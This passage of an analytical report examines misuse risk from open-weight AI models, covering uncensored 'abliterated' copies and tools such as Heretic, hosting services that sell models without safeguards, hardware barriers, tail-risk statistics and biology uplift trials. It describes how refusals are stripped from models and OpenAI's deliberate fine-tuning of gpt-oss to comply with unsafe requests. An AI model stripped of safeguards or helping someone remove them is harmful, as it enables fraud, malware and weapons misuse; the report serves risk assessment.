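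Average download counts are also misleading. The models in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* averaged 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. The tenth most popular had 2.6 million, so the top ten account for at least a seventh of the total, and a typical model has far fewer downloads than the average.

Even a perfect count of downloaders would not show what they did with the model. The closest evidence comes from published software built around altered models. 10a Labs found 1,643 such programs on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and classified 25% as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for purposes such as fraud or writing malware. The other 75% could serve harmless or harmful ends. General chatbots were the largest group, at 37% of the total, and another 16% of the programs processed documents. Public code is a skewed sample because competent criminals have little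 reason to publish their tools, and people who just chat with a model at home publish nothing.

The same data provide a rough test of whether more altered models lead to more use. After Heretic made it possible to alter a model with a single command, the number of original altered models produced each month rose almost fourfold, from about 89. The number of new programs on GitHub had also grown, from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 by late 2025. But that growth accelerated in mid-2025, months before Heretic was available. 10a Labs links it to Ollama, a program that downloads and runs a model with one command. Ease of installation seems to have mattered more than the number of models available.

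Download counts for image models have the same flaws, but they are better evidence of how people use the models. A file trained on one woman's photographs has few uses other than depicting her, mostly without her consent. A person who downloads an uncensored language model may want to write malware, or may want to discuss the plot of a crime novel after another chatbot refused.

### What the altered copy can do

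An add-on gives an image model a subject it lacked, whereas abliteration adds no knowledge or skill to a language model. Hadley (2026), in *Guardrails Under Test*, separates a model's capability, which limits the help it could give, from its willingness to give that help. Removing the refusals increases only the willingness. It can slightly lower the capability, because the alteration is imprecise and sometimes damages the model's performance on other things.

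A count of derivatives means something different for language models than for deepfake models. If the number of deepfake models doubles, the number of people targeted may roughly double too, though somewhat less because several models can depict the same celebrity. But a second abliterated copy of Llama 3.1 8B does nothing that the first could not. In the 10a Labs data, 41% of the entries had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Thousands of models that size could matter less than one altered copy of the strongest open model.

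Extra copies make a model harder to suppress. Other people have posted about 1,800 repackaged copies of the 192 originals from one producer, huihui-ai, so deleting the originals would achieve little. But just three accounts made 52% of all the compressed copies, while 61% of the people who remove refusals had published only one model. Uploads of deepfake models were similarly uneven, with one user posting 975 and about half of the uploaders posting only one.

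For language models, then, the original release is still worth studying. A developer that removes the refusals from its own model before publishing it can learn most of what others will be able to get from altered copies. Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, wants developers to do this and publish the results. He knew of no major open-weight release for which this had been done, although OpenAI's study of worst-case fine-tuning on its gpt-oss models comes close.

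There are exceptions, because people also commonly fine-tune language models to add a skill or style. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) estimates that models derived by supervised fine-tuning receive 21% of downloads on Hugging Face. Some modified models do more than remove refusals. 10a Labs describes one fine-tuned for explicit fiction, and Casper and colleagues cite research on variants trained specifically for malicious tasks. A group with the right documents could also try to restore knowledge that a developer had filtered out.

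More often, the specialised part is in the software around the model. One GitHub user published two hacking tools, including one for generating malware, both built on the same widely shared uncensored model. The malicious part was in the instructions and the user interface, and the user didn't need to change the weights again. A search of model-sharing sites would miss tools like these, and testing the model before release might miss them too. Better software can also help an old model do more, so the limit on its abilities that a developer measures at release may be too low a year later.

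### Memory and hosting companies

A computer has to hold a model's weights in memory to run it at a useful speed. The space they need is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes that each one takes up, usually two. A model with one billion parameters, about the size of the original Stable Diffusion, needs

1,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 2 gigabytes

and fits on a modest graphics card. A model with one trillion parameters needs

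1,000,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 2,000 gigabytes.

Kimi K2, an open language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about a trillion parameters, which take up about 2,000 gigabytes at two bytes each. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 32 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model would take 63 cards. Compressing the model to half a byte per parameter lowers its quality somewhat but reduces the total to 500 gigabytes, or 16 cards, not counting the memory the model needs while it runs.

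Kimi K2 uses only 32 billion of its parameters for each token, which saves computation but not much memory, because the next token may need different parameters. An owner who accepts slower answers can keep most of the model in ordinary memory, which is cheaper than a graphics card's.

People who can't run the model themselves have to pay a company to run it for them. Like the developer of a closed model, that company can keep records of requests, check who its customers are and refuse some of them. No company had this control over image models that people ran at home. Civitai could stop sharing a file, but it could not see what people did with the copies they already had.

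How much this helps depends on whether the company wants to exercise control, and some companies make a business of not doing so. Venice.ai sells access to 144 models, including mainstream closed ones and several advertised as uncensored, one of which was made with Heretic. It also commissioned an uncensored model from the creator of Dolphin, a popular family of uncensored models. The commissioned model reportedly refuses 2.2% of requests, and community accounts have since made 73 repackaged copies of it. Abliteration AI already sells access to altered versions of much larger models.

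Hadley calls the size of the largest models "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property", which disappears once someone with enough hardware offers the public an altered version. He suggests that companies running models for others should check customers who use models stripped of their safeguards at scale. Such checks would not reach a service in a country that doesn't require them, though pressure from payment processors might, as it did with Civitai.

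A determined group can avoid such services by renting the hardware. A common type of server has eight data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes each, and the total of 640 is enough for the compressed trillion-parameter model. At a few dollars an hour per processor, the server costs perhaps $20 or $30 an hour. The company that rents it out knows who is paying but usually can't see what the machine is doing. So the hardware barrier stops casual users much more reliably than it stops an organised group with a little money. It therefore protects better against harms that add up over many casual users, as those from image models did, than against a harm that a single group could cause.

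### How long the hardware barrier lasts

The barrier also weakens over time, because developers keep fitting more capability into smaller models. The research group Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the best models that can run on a single gaming card costing under $2,500 matched the world's strongest models of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, a 32-billion-parameter model that LG released in July 2025 scored 74% on a set of difficult science questions. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% the previous December, when it was among the best models available.

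Test scores probably overstate the abilities of the small models. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to optimise small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. Smaller models can also store fewer obscure facts, and a reasoning test may not reveal those gaps.

The best open models of any size are closer to the frontier. They have trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026, a slightly wider gap than in October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). If the older estimate for gaming cards still holds, home users are between two and eight months behind people who can run the largest open models. That range is rough because the two estimates come from different dates and methods.

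Osman (2026), a practitioner, expects a longer wait. In *The Desktop Frontier*, a talk at an industry conference, Osman forecast that a model running on a single RTX 5090 would match GLM 5.2, a leading open model at the time, in roughly 18 months. This is one person's prediction, but it concerns practical coding work, where small models may lag further than they do on exam questions.

On either view, a capability that needs a server today will probably run on a gaming card within a year or two. People with servers will have better models by then, so a gap will remain. That gap helps protect people when defenders use the newest models to find and repair the weaknesses that attackers look for, because an attacker with last year's model is at a disadvantage. It only delays harms that require a fixed level of skill, such as enough chemistry to make a particular poison, because attackers can wait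 for models that run at home to reach that level.

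## Is the worst harm bounded, and what do years without a catastrophe prove?

Intimate fakes harm one victim at a time, whereas a group that used a language model to help build and release a pathogen could kill a great many people at once. Records from the past four years can be used to predict fairly well how many fakes people will make next year, but four years without a mass-casualty attack are a poor basis for predicting the next four, because most four-year periods would pass without one even if the danger were intolerably high.

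### A steady total and a rare disaster

Suppose that people commit 100,000 acts of abuse with a model in an average year, and that each act is independent of the others. The count in any one year will differ from the average by chance. For independent events, the typical difference, or standard deviation, is the square root of the average:

√100,000 ≈ 316

That is about 0.3%. In 19 years out of 20, the count would fall between roughly 99,400 and 100,600. One year's count therefore predicts the next very closely unless people's behaviour or tools change, and a large change would show up in the count.

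Real counts are less steady, partly because acts of abuse are not fully independent. The IWF assessed roughly 4,500 AI-generated images in 2025. If each had come from a separate offender, chance would typically have changed that total by about 1.5%. But one offender can upload hundreds of images. If they came in batches of 100, there were only 45 batches, and chance would typically have changed the total by 15%. Even then, chance would be unlikely to explain the count for the first half of 2026, which was 40% higher than the total for all of 2025.

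Now suppose that a model creates a 1% chance each year of an event that kills a million people. The expected number of deaths, meaning the average over many imagined repetitions of the same year, is

0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000

and the chance of getting through four years without such an event is

0.99⁴ ≈ 0.96

So a four-year record would have a 96% chance of showing no deaths and a 4% chance of showing at least a million, which averages to 250,000 or more a year. Neither is close to the true average of 10,000 a year. It would take 69 years to have an even chance of seeing one event.

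The worst harm is a tail event, one so rare and severe that it can account for most of the total expected harm even if it has never appeared in the record. Years without a catastrophe should therefore change a careful person's estimate of the risk very little. Suppose she thinks a yearly risk of 1% and no risk at all are equally likely. Four years without a catastrophe are certain if there is no risk and 96% likely if the risk is 1%, so her confidence that the risk is real should fall from 50% to 49%.

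### Heavy tails

Real disasters come in all sizes, so it matters how quickly they become rarer as they get larger. In a heavy-tailed distribution, they become rarer slowly enough that a few huge events can make up much of the total. The standard example is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an event is larger than some size *x* is

P(X > *x*) = (*x*ₘ / *x*)^α

where *x*ₘ is the smallest size the formula covers and α is the tail index. With an index of 2, events ten times as large are 100 times rarer. With an index of 1, they are only ten times rarer.

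The mean exists only if α is greater than 1, in which case it equals α*x*ₘ/(α − 1). The variance, which measures how widely events scatter around the mean, exists only if α is greater than 2. If the index α is exactly 1, events that kill between 10,000 and 100,000 people are ten times rarer than events that kill between 1,000 and 10,000, but also ten times as deadly, so both ranges add the same amount to the expected total. Each further tenfold range adds that amount again, so the sum grows without limit and the mean does not exist. If the index is below 1, each larger range adds more than the last, and *Theory of Financial Risk* shows that the largest single value then tends to dominate the total.

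Any actual set of disasters still has a finite average, but *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* explains that when the underlying mean is infinite, that average is no guide to the average of the next set. Most sets have a modest average, but occasionally one includes an event much larger than all the others, which makes its average far higher.

Harm that reproduces itself can produce a tail like this. For example, an outbreak might double in size every week and have an even chance of ending each week. About one such outbreak in a thousand would last ten weeks, growing about a thousandfold. Outbreaks a thousand times as large are therefore a thousand times as rare, which is a tail index of 1. Intimate fakes don't grow like this, because although people may copy a picture many times, every copy depicts the same victim.

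Historical data give some support to the idea that epidemics have very heavy tails. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, collected data on 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median death toll was 76,000 and the mean was 4.9 million, over 60 times as high. For epidemics that killed more than about 200,000 people, they estimated a tail index of about 0.6, which means that an epidemic ten times as deadly is only about four times rarer. An index that low implies an infinite mean, but deaths can't exceed the world's population, and after allowing for this limit they put the mean at 7 million. They regard comparing epidemic deaths with deaths from car accidents as a common and harmful error, because car accidents don't multiply as infections do.

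The exact tail index is doubtful. *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020) reanalysed the same data and found that distributions without a power-law tail could explain them equally well. Cirillo and Taleb's estimate is only a little over one standard error away from the range in which the mean is finite. They got similar results after randomly changing each death toll by up to 20%, but this only tests the effect of errors in the chronicles and doesn't make up for having so few great epidemics in the data. However, the gap between the mean and the median doesn't depend on the choice of curve, and a historian who missed the few worst epidemics would badly underestimate the average.

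Terrorism is a more hopeful example, because we do seem able to learn about the largest attacks from the smaller ones. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) studied 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007 and found a tail index of about 1.4 (they report the exponent of the density, 2.4, which is one higher). At that value the mean is finite but the variance is infinite, so yearly totals are much less steady than the square-root rule suggests.

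They then removed the attacks of September 11, 2001, which killed nearly six times as many people as the next largest attack, and fitted several curves to the rest. The curves gave an estimated 11 to 35% chance of at least one attack that large during the period. The estimate was similar when they used only data from before 1999. A statistician in 1998 could therefore have seen that such an attack was reasonably likely, although no earlier attack had come close to that size.

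This is the best argument for using a record of ordinary misuse to forecast a catastrophe. But it works only if the same process produces small and large events, as Clauset and Woodard assume for terrorism. Bombings that kill ten people and bombings that kill hundreds plausibly come from the same process, but intimate fakes and engineered pandemics don't, so counting fakes can't give an estimate of the chance of a pandemic. Clauset and Woodard also note that tested models are particularly lacking for attacks with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

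### How much quiet years rule out

Quiet years do count against very high rates. If catastrophes happen independently at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in *T* years is e^(−λ*T*). The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a record this quiet would have only a 5% chance:

e^(−λ*T*) = 0.05

λ = −ln(0.05) / *T* ≈ 3 / *T*

After four years without a catastrophe, the limit is 3/4, or 0.75 catastrophes a year. That is enough to reject a rate of one catastrophe a year, but not one every two years. The table compares this limit with the chance of seeing no catastrophe when the true risk is 1% a year.

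| Quiet years | 95% upper limit on the yearly rate | Chance of a record this quiet if the risk is 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 12 | 99.7% |
| 1 | 3 | 99% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 96% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 90% |
| 100 | 0.03 | 37% |
| 300 | 0.01 | 5% |

Medical researchers use the same bound, called the rule of three. If none of *n* patients in a trial suffers a side effect, the upper limit on its probability is 3/*n*. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a version of the formula for other confidence levels, and a lower confidence level gives a lower limit. But even at 50% confidence, which is no better than a coin toss, the limit after four years without a catastrophe is 0.17 catastrophes a year.

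Counting users instead of years does not give a tighter bound on the risk to society. Suppose a million people use a model for a year and none of them causes a catastrophe. The upper limit is then three in a million per user. If another million people use the model next year, the limit for all of them together is three catastrophes, the same as the simpler calculation gives for one quiet year. A limit of three in a million can reassure a patient because she is only one of the million, but society bears the risk from all the users at once.

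*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends that anyone who reads that a trial found no side effects ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, and how many patients they studied and for how long. The first question matters because a record can be empty only because nobody reported anything. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a survey in which nobody in a city reports a burglary, which is much stronger evidence that burglaries are rare if 99% of residents answered than if 10% did.

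Years without a catastrophe are evidence only if the catastrophe could have happened in them, so the record for language models is weaker than it first appears. The four years since Stable Diffusion's release count for intimate fakes but not for AI-assisted pathogens. Years in which language models were too weak to help with a pathogen don't count either. There is no agreement on when open models became capable enough, or on whether they have. If one did so three months ago, the upper limit is 3/0.25, or 12 catastrophes a year, because even at an average of one a month there would be a one in twenty chance of having seen none so far.

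Three months may also overstate the exposure, because an attack takes time to prepare. A group that downloaded the model on its first day might still be looking for equipment. A long safe record with one generation of models is weak evidence about a later generation that can do something new, because exposure to a new capability begins only when a model that has it is released.

None of this means that a catastrophe every month, or even every other year, is likely, because an upper limit is not an estimate. In drug safety, where regulators require the rule, *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can suggest some unobserved side effects are more common than they are. Trained biologists and chemists were around long before the models, and very few have tried to kill large numbers of people. That is a good reason to start with a low estimate.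 But the number may be low partly because the people who wanted to do it lacked the skill, and a capable model could weaken that barrier. The months without a catastrophe since its release do little to show whether it has.

### Is media harm really bounded?

A single fake picture can do only limited damage, but many fakes together can do more than the sum of their separate harms. Rishi Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford, described one way this happens in Tech Brew's October 2024 interview *Are open-source AI models worth the risk?* Police looking for abused children have to work out which images show a real child who needs rescue, and synthetic images that they can't tell from photographs take time away from that search. Citing the IWF, Bommasani said the amount of child sexual abuse material online had grown about tenfold in a year or so. That figure is hard to reconcile with the small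 share of AI-generated material in the IWF's own casework, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact number.

For example, suppose a police unit can examine 1,000 files a week and receives 900, all of real children. If 200 synthetic files also arrive, the unit has to leave 100 of the 1,100 files unopened, and about 82 of those show real children. The first 100 synthetic files use up the spare capacity, and each one after that leaves one more file unopened. The children who suffer most may therefore be ones whom no model ever depicted.

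Images also stay in circulation. If people make 1,000 fakes a year and nobody removes any, 4,000 are available after four years, and a victim from the first year may still be finding new copies. A yearly count of new images leaves out the older ones that are still available.

Even a single scam using a cloned voice can do a lot of harm. A caller imitating a relative can take a family's savings, and one imitating a company director can take as much as the finance department can transfer. If fraud losses are heavy-tailed, a few cases may account for much of the total, and one year's losses will predict the next year's less well than one year's count of pictures predicts the next year's count. Bommasani placed the evidence on voice cloning between the very strong evidence on sexual imagery and the weak evidence on biological weapons. He said it was still unclear how well society's existing defences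 against such scams would cope.

A media catastrophe is possible, since a convincing fake recording of a head of state during a military crisis might help start a war. Four years without such a war give the same upper limit as before, 0.75 a year, so the record can't be the reason for thinking that media harm is bounded. A better reason is that a fake recording has to convince people who have other sources of information and a strong motive to check, while a pathogen infects people whatever they believe. That makes a media catastrophe much less likely, though not impossible.

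The other half of the contrast needs correcting too, because people mostly seem to misuse language models for ordinary crimes. The openly malicious programs that 10a Labs found on GitHub look like tools for harming victims one at a time or in batches, though they don't show how much damage anyone did. The expected yearly harm from an open language model therefore has two parts:

(ordinary incidents × average harm) + (yearly chance of a catastrophe × its size)

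The media record can help with the first part. Open language models will probably add to scams and harassment the way open image models added to intimate fakes, by making them easier for many people, and a year or two of good records should show roughly how much. The media record provides no estimate of the second part. Few incidents in the first part would be no evidence that the second is small, because a model could be useless to fraudsters, who already manage well without it, and still supply the one step that a group of poisoners lacked.

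### Putting a price on a scenario

An argument from rare disasters can seem to justify anything. Someone can imagine an event that kills all eight billion people, give it one chance in 10,000 each year, and arrive at 800,000 expected deaths a year. A year without the event would not prove the estimate wrong. The same reasoning could support banning chemistry textbooks, or requiring every model to be open because a closed one might keep a scientist from stopping the next pandemic. If the method can support opposite policies, its conclusion depends on who picks the probabilities.

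Insurers already estimate losses from disasters that have never happened. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) begins with an exercise from the American terrorism insurance programme. In the scenario, a car bomb containing 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium explodes on a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 on a Tuesday morning, and a light wind carries the caesium about ten kilometres to the northeast. Insurers have to estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

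Carpenter and colleagues propose doing this regularly for AI. One group would write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes. A separate group of underwriters, who are experienced in pricing risks, would estimate how often each might happen and how much damage it would do. An agency would multiply the two figures, add the result to a running total, publish it and commission the next scenario. The method is meant to counter what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that the worst past event is the worst that can happen.

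They also calculate what an analyst misses by relying on history alone. If a catastrophe has a yearly rate λ and an average loss ξ, and this analyst would take it into account only with probability π, the estimate falls short on average by

(1 − π) × λ × ξ

The earlier example of a 1% annual risk of a million deaths amounts to 10,000 expected deaths a year. An analyst with a one in ten chance of considering that risk would miss, on average, 9,000 of them.

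A detailed scenario gives people something specific to disagree about. In one that Carpenter and colleagues sketch, a terrorist uses a model to find a nerve agent that is cheap to make, gets into a laboratory, makes five vials and leaves traces in 20 New York subway cars. They don't estimate its probability, but it is easy to see how someone might begin. Suppose that 20 people a year try something like this, one in ten gets useful instructions, one in 20 of those makes a working agent, and one in ten of those spreads it effectively:

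20 × 1/10 × 1/20 × 1/10 = 0.01

These numbers are invented, but someone who thinks 1% a year is absurd now has to say which of them is wrong, and someone who wants to reduce the risk can look for the step that is easiest to block. Estimates like these can also show that a frightening scenario deserves little attention. An event that would kill a million people, but has a one in ten million chance of happening each year, adds 0.1 expected deaths a year.

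One group writes the stories and another, the underwriters, sets the odds, which is meant to keep exaggeration out of the estimates. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that this fails if the underwriters are as anxious as the writers. An inflated estimate could then lead a regulator to prohibit a technology that an analyst with no imagination would have allowed. For the method to correct exaggeration, they assume that underwriters judge the odds of a disaster more accurately the larger it is. They offer no evidence for this, and the opposite seems at least as likely, because underwriters have the least data on the largest disasters. They do reject the crudest form of the tail argument, that a horrific imagined outcome should by itself lead to the most restrictive response.

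The insurance precedent is also weaker than it looks. In the Atlanta exercise, underwriters mainly estimate losses and take the explosion as given. Engineers know a good deal about what caesium does to a city centre, but it is much harder to estimate how often someone will try to use it, and the dispute about AI is over how often people will attempt harm. Insurers who misprice house fires find out within a year or two, but they may never find out that they mispriced a hypothetical pandemic. If all the underwriters err in the same direction, more rounds of estimates won't correct the error.

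The proofs in *Dark Speculation* require losses to have a finite mean and a moment-generating function, a mathematical tool for calculating averages and variances. A Pareto distribution has no such function. Capping losses at the world's population removes this formal problem. But if the tail is as heavy as the one Cirillo and Taleb estimated for epidemics, the average then depends mostly on the few worst scenarios, whose probabilities are the hardest to judge. The framework also counts 10,000 deaths a year for a century as equal to a single event that kills a million people, although many governments would pay more to prevent the single event.

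Putting numbers on a tail risk therefore makes arguments about it easier to criticise but does not settle them. Two competent underwriters could put the yearly chance of the same scenario at 1% and at 0.01%. If the event would kill a million people, those estimates imply 10,000 and 100 expected deaths a year, a difference that could easily change a decision about whether to publish a model. Four more years without a catastrophe would hardly help to choose between the estimates, since the chance of such a period is 96% on the higher one and 99.96% on the lower. It would be more useful to test the individual steps in the scenario, such as whether people with little training get further with a model's help.

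## What evidence can stand in for a catastrophe that has not happened?

One large trial has tested whether language models help untrained people make progress in a laboratory. Models from mid-2025 gave them little or no help in completing a demanding series of tasks. That is reassuring about those models, but people can now download models that are probably better, and nobody appears to have published a similar trial of them.

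Analysts needed no such trial for image models, because organisations such as the IWF could count the harm once it had happened. For a catastrophe that has not happened, they need other evidence. Besides running trials, they try to make a model as dangerous as possible before its release, ask experts for probabilities and write out how an attack might unfold.

### Novices in a real laboratory

"Uplift" is the ability that a model adds to a person's own, and it looks large on tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang (2026) compared novices who could use language models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of biology problems relevant to security. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models often scored higher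 alone than the novices did with them, so the novices weren't getting the best out of them.

Doing an experiment is harder than answering questions about it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on the laboratory work itself. Earlier hands-on studies had ten participants or fewer. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the production of a virus.

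In a randomized trial, 76 people had only the internet, and 77 also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without their safety classifiers, so their help was closer to that of a model with its safeguards removed. Participants knew the goal of each task but had to work out how to reach it. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

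Three of the tasks formed the core sequence. Five people with only the internet completed it (6.6%), compared with four people with models (5.2%). The group with models did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. For example, 68.8% of them succeeded at the task that required keeping cells alive, compared with 55.3% of the others. They also did better on 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. But none of the differences in task success was statistically significant across all participants.

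### What nine successes can rule out

Only nine people completed the core sequence, which limits what anyone can learn from the comparison. The two groups were almost the same size, so if models make no difference, each success is equally likely to come from either. If models double a novice's chance, about two successes in three should come from the group that had them. More generally, if models multiply the chance by *k*, that group's expected share of the successes is

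*k* / (*k* + 1)

The table shows how often chance alone would give the group with models four or fewer of the nine successes, calculated from this share.

| True effect of models on a novice's chance | Probability of four or fewer successes out of nine |
|---|---|
| No effect | 50% |
| Doubles it | 14% |
| Triples it | 5% |
| Multiplies it by five | 1% |

The result is therefore strong evidence against a fivefold effect but weak evidence against a doubling. Hong and colleagues used a more exact method to calculate an interval of 0.24 to 2.62, which leads to much the same conclusion. Models might have cut a novice's chance by three quarters or raised it more than two and a half times.

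Hong and colleagues had planned for many more successes, assuming rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the success rate they saw in the internet group, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only 36% of the time, and a tripling 73% of the time.

The researchers also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that a novice with language models was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as one without them, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the true effect was positive. They turned to this analysis because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance. Still, the trial as a whole suggests that language models probably helped a little, and probably not a great deal.

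For the risk to society, the number of extra people who can do the work matters more than the ratio. In GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Luca Righetti, who was also a senior author of the trial, estimated how much an increase might matter. He supposed that AI enabled an extra ten in every hundred science graduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helped them to plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, which he equated with 12,000 extra expected deaths a year. Those figures imply that the average epidemic would kill about 1.4 million people:

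12,000 / (0.010 − 0.0015) ≈ 1,400,000

The trial is evidence against an increase of 10 percentage points for the models of mid-2025, because a rough 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from 10 points worse with models to 7 points better. But the tasks were only a stand-in for the work Righetti had in mind. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the tasks and did not ask anyone to combine them into one project. An attacker would have none of these advantages, so a participant who succeeded in the trial might still have failed at an attack.

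Other features of the trial could make it too reassuring. Participants had eight weeks and were not allowed to study at home, whereas an attacker could take a year. The trial also measured how novices do on average, but a catastrophe needs only one unusually able and persistent person. Five people completed the core tasks without any model, so people like that may not be very rare.

### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

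How long the result stays reassuring depends on why the models didn't help. They may not have helped because laboratory work requires tacit knowledge, the practical skill people pick up by doing and watching. Some evidence from the trial supports this. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, and people who used the models more did no better at keeping cells alive. If manual skill was the main obstacle, a model that knows more biology may not help much.

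The other possibility is that the models gave bad advice. Joe Torres, another senior author, said they would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found frequent errors in participants' conversations with the models. It contrasts a mid-2025 model that recommended the wrong materials and method with a 2026 model that recommended the right ones. Developers can correct bad advice by training a better model, so if this explanation is right, the trial's result may already be out of date.

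Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*. Drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, they argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Both articles come from SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, and neither shows that novices with a 2026 model succeed more often. A person with perfect instructions can still contaminate the sample, so only another trial can show how much the better advice helps.

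The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to Righetti, writing for METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI systems can do. Developers released four new frontier models while it was running. Righetti suggests repeating such trials about twice a year and relying on quicker tests in between. If a trial then finds that a model is more dangerous than expected, its developer can tighten the safeguards.

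Righetti acknowledges that this plan doesn't work for irreversible releases, which rules it out for open-weight models. Trials of closed models could still give some warning if the results arrive before open models catch up, which has recently taken roughly four to six months. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026, by which time the best open models had probably caught up with most of the models in the trial.

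### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can test how dangerous the model could become if someone altered it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make OpenAI's gpt-oss as dangerous as they could before the company released it. Most developers had reported only how often the original model refused harmful requests, which is weak evidence of what the model will do once someone has altered it.

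The researchers played the role of an attacker who had technical expertise, good training data and perhaps millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but who couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning, rewarding gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. It kept its general abilities. They then trained it to search the web while answering biology questions and to find errors in written laboratory procedures. They did a similar exercise for hacking.

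OpenAI compared a version of gpt-oss that had been given extra training with a version of o3, its closed model, that did not refuse requests. The altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the others. OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell short of its "High" threshold, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Even after the extra training, gpt-oss was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

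The altered model was generally better at biology than the open models available at the time, mostly by small margins. On outside tests run with SecureBio, it scored 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological help people could already get from open models. That conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

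The comparison was uneven because the researchers gave only their own model the extra training. DeepSeek R1 might have closed the gap with the same training. That would strengthen the case that gpt-oss added little, but it would also mean that the open models already available were more dangerous than their scores suggested. The tests also measured answers to questions, and the contrast between Zhang's results and those of Hong and colleagues shows that high scores can mean little in a laboratory.

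The study also helps explain why filtering seemed to have little effect on gpt-oss. OpenAI reused an earlier model's filter for hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as a similar model whose biology data OpenAI had not cut this way. Halving the data on a subject is much milder than removing it, so this result is weak evidence against the stricter filtering that O'Brien and colleagues tested.

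A more general problem is that measuring marginal risk against the best existing open model can hide a cumulative increase. Suppose ten developers each release a model that scores 3 points higher than the one before. Each can truthfully report that its model adds little, but together they have raised the score by 30 points. A developer could avoid this by also comparing its model with a fixed level of capability. Wallace and colleagues did this with o3 and the "High" threshold, and that part of their method will stay useful for longer.

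The open models compared with gpt-oss date from the middle of 2025, and Chinese companies have since released much stronger ones, such as GLM-5.3. At the time of the study, OpenAI was already treating a newer closed model, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" for biology. If biological ability follows the general trend, open models should have reached that level during the first half of 2026. This estimate relies on general test scores, and an open model could lag further in biology if its developer filtered the training data well. Even so, a new open model that only matches its rivals is now matching much more capable models than those gpt-oss was compared with.

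### Asking forecasters for the whole probability

The chance of an attack depends partly on how many people will try, which neither a trial nor a test of the model's abilities can measure. Forecasters try to estimate the overall risk. In its 2025 study *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalist forecasters, about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models had reached several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

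Models seem to have met that condition. On SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, individual experts scored an average of 22% on the portions they took, while the latest models score between 55% and 61%, about the same as teams of top virologists, according to Hindustan Times. That does not necessarily make 1.5% the experts' estimate for the real world, because the condition was one of a set, and forecasters may expect more from a capability when they imagine it than once it exists.

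The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* also includes estimates of how mitigations would change the risk. When the mitigations are safeguards on the model, the estimated benefit applies to an open-weight model only if those safeguards still work after the weights are released.

The institute later checked some forecasts against a result. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the outcome of the novice trial. They included biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The median forecast was that 12% of novices would complete the core tasks without models and 27% with them. The virologists were furthest off, with forecasts of 30% and 40%, and the superforecasters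 were closest, with 8% and 16%. The groups were small, so their order could partly be luck.

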